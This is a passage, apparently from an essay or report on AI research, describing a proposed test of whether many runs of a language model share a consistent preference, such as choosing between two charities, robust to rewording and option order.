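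The second row of the table is the easiest to check. Researchers could give 100 runs of a model different jobs, then offer each run the same unrelated choice, such as which of two charities should receive a small donation. If the runs split 52 to 48, they would show no shared preference, however well each run did its job. If newer models moved towards 95 to 5 on many such choices, and kept the same preferences when researchers changed the wording and order of the options, that would be evidence of a preference in the weights. The researchers would also need to check that developers had not trained the models to give a standard answer.
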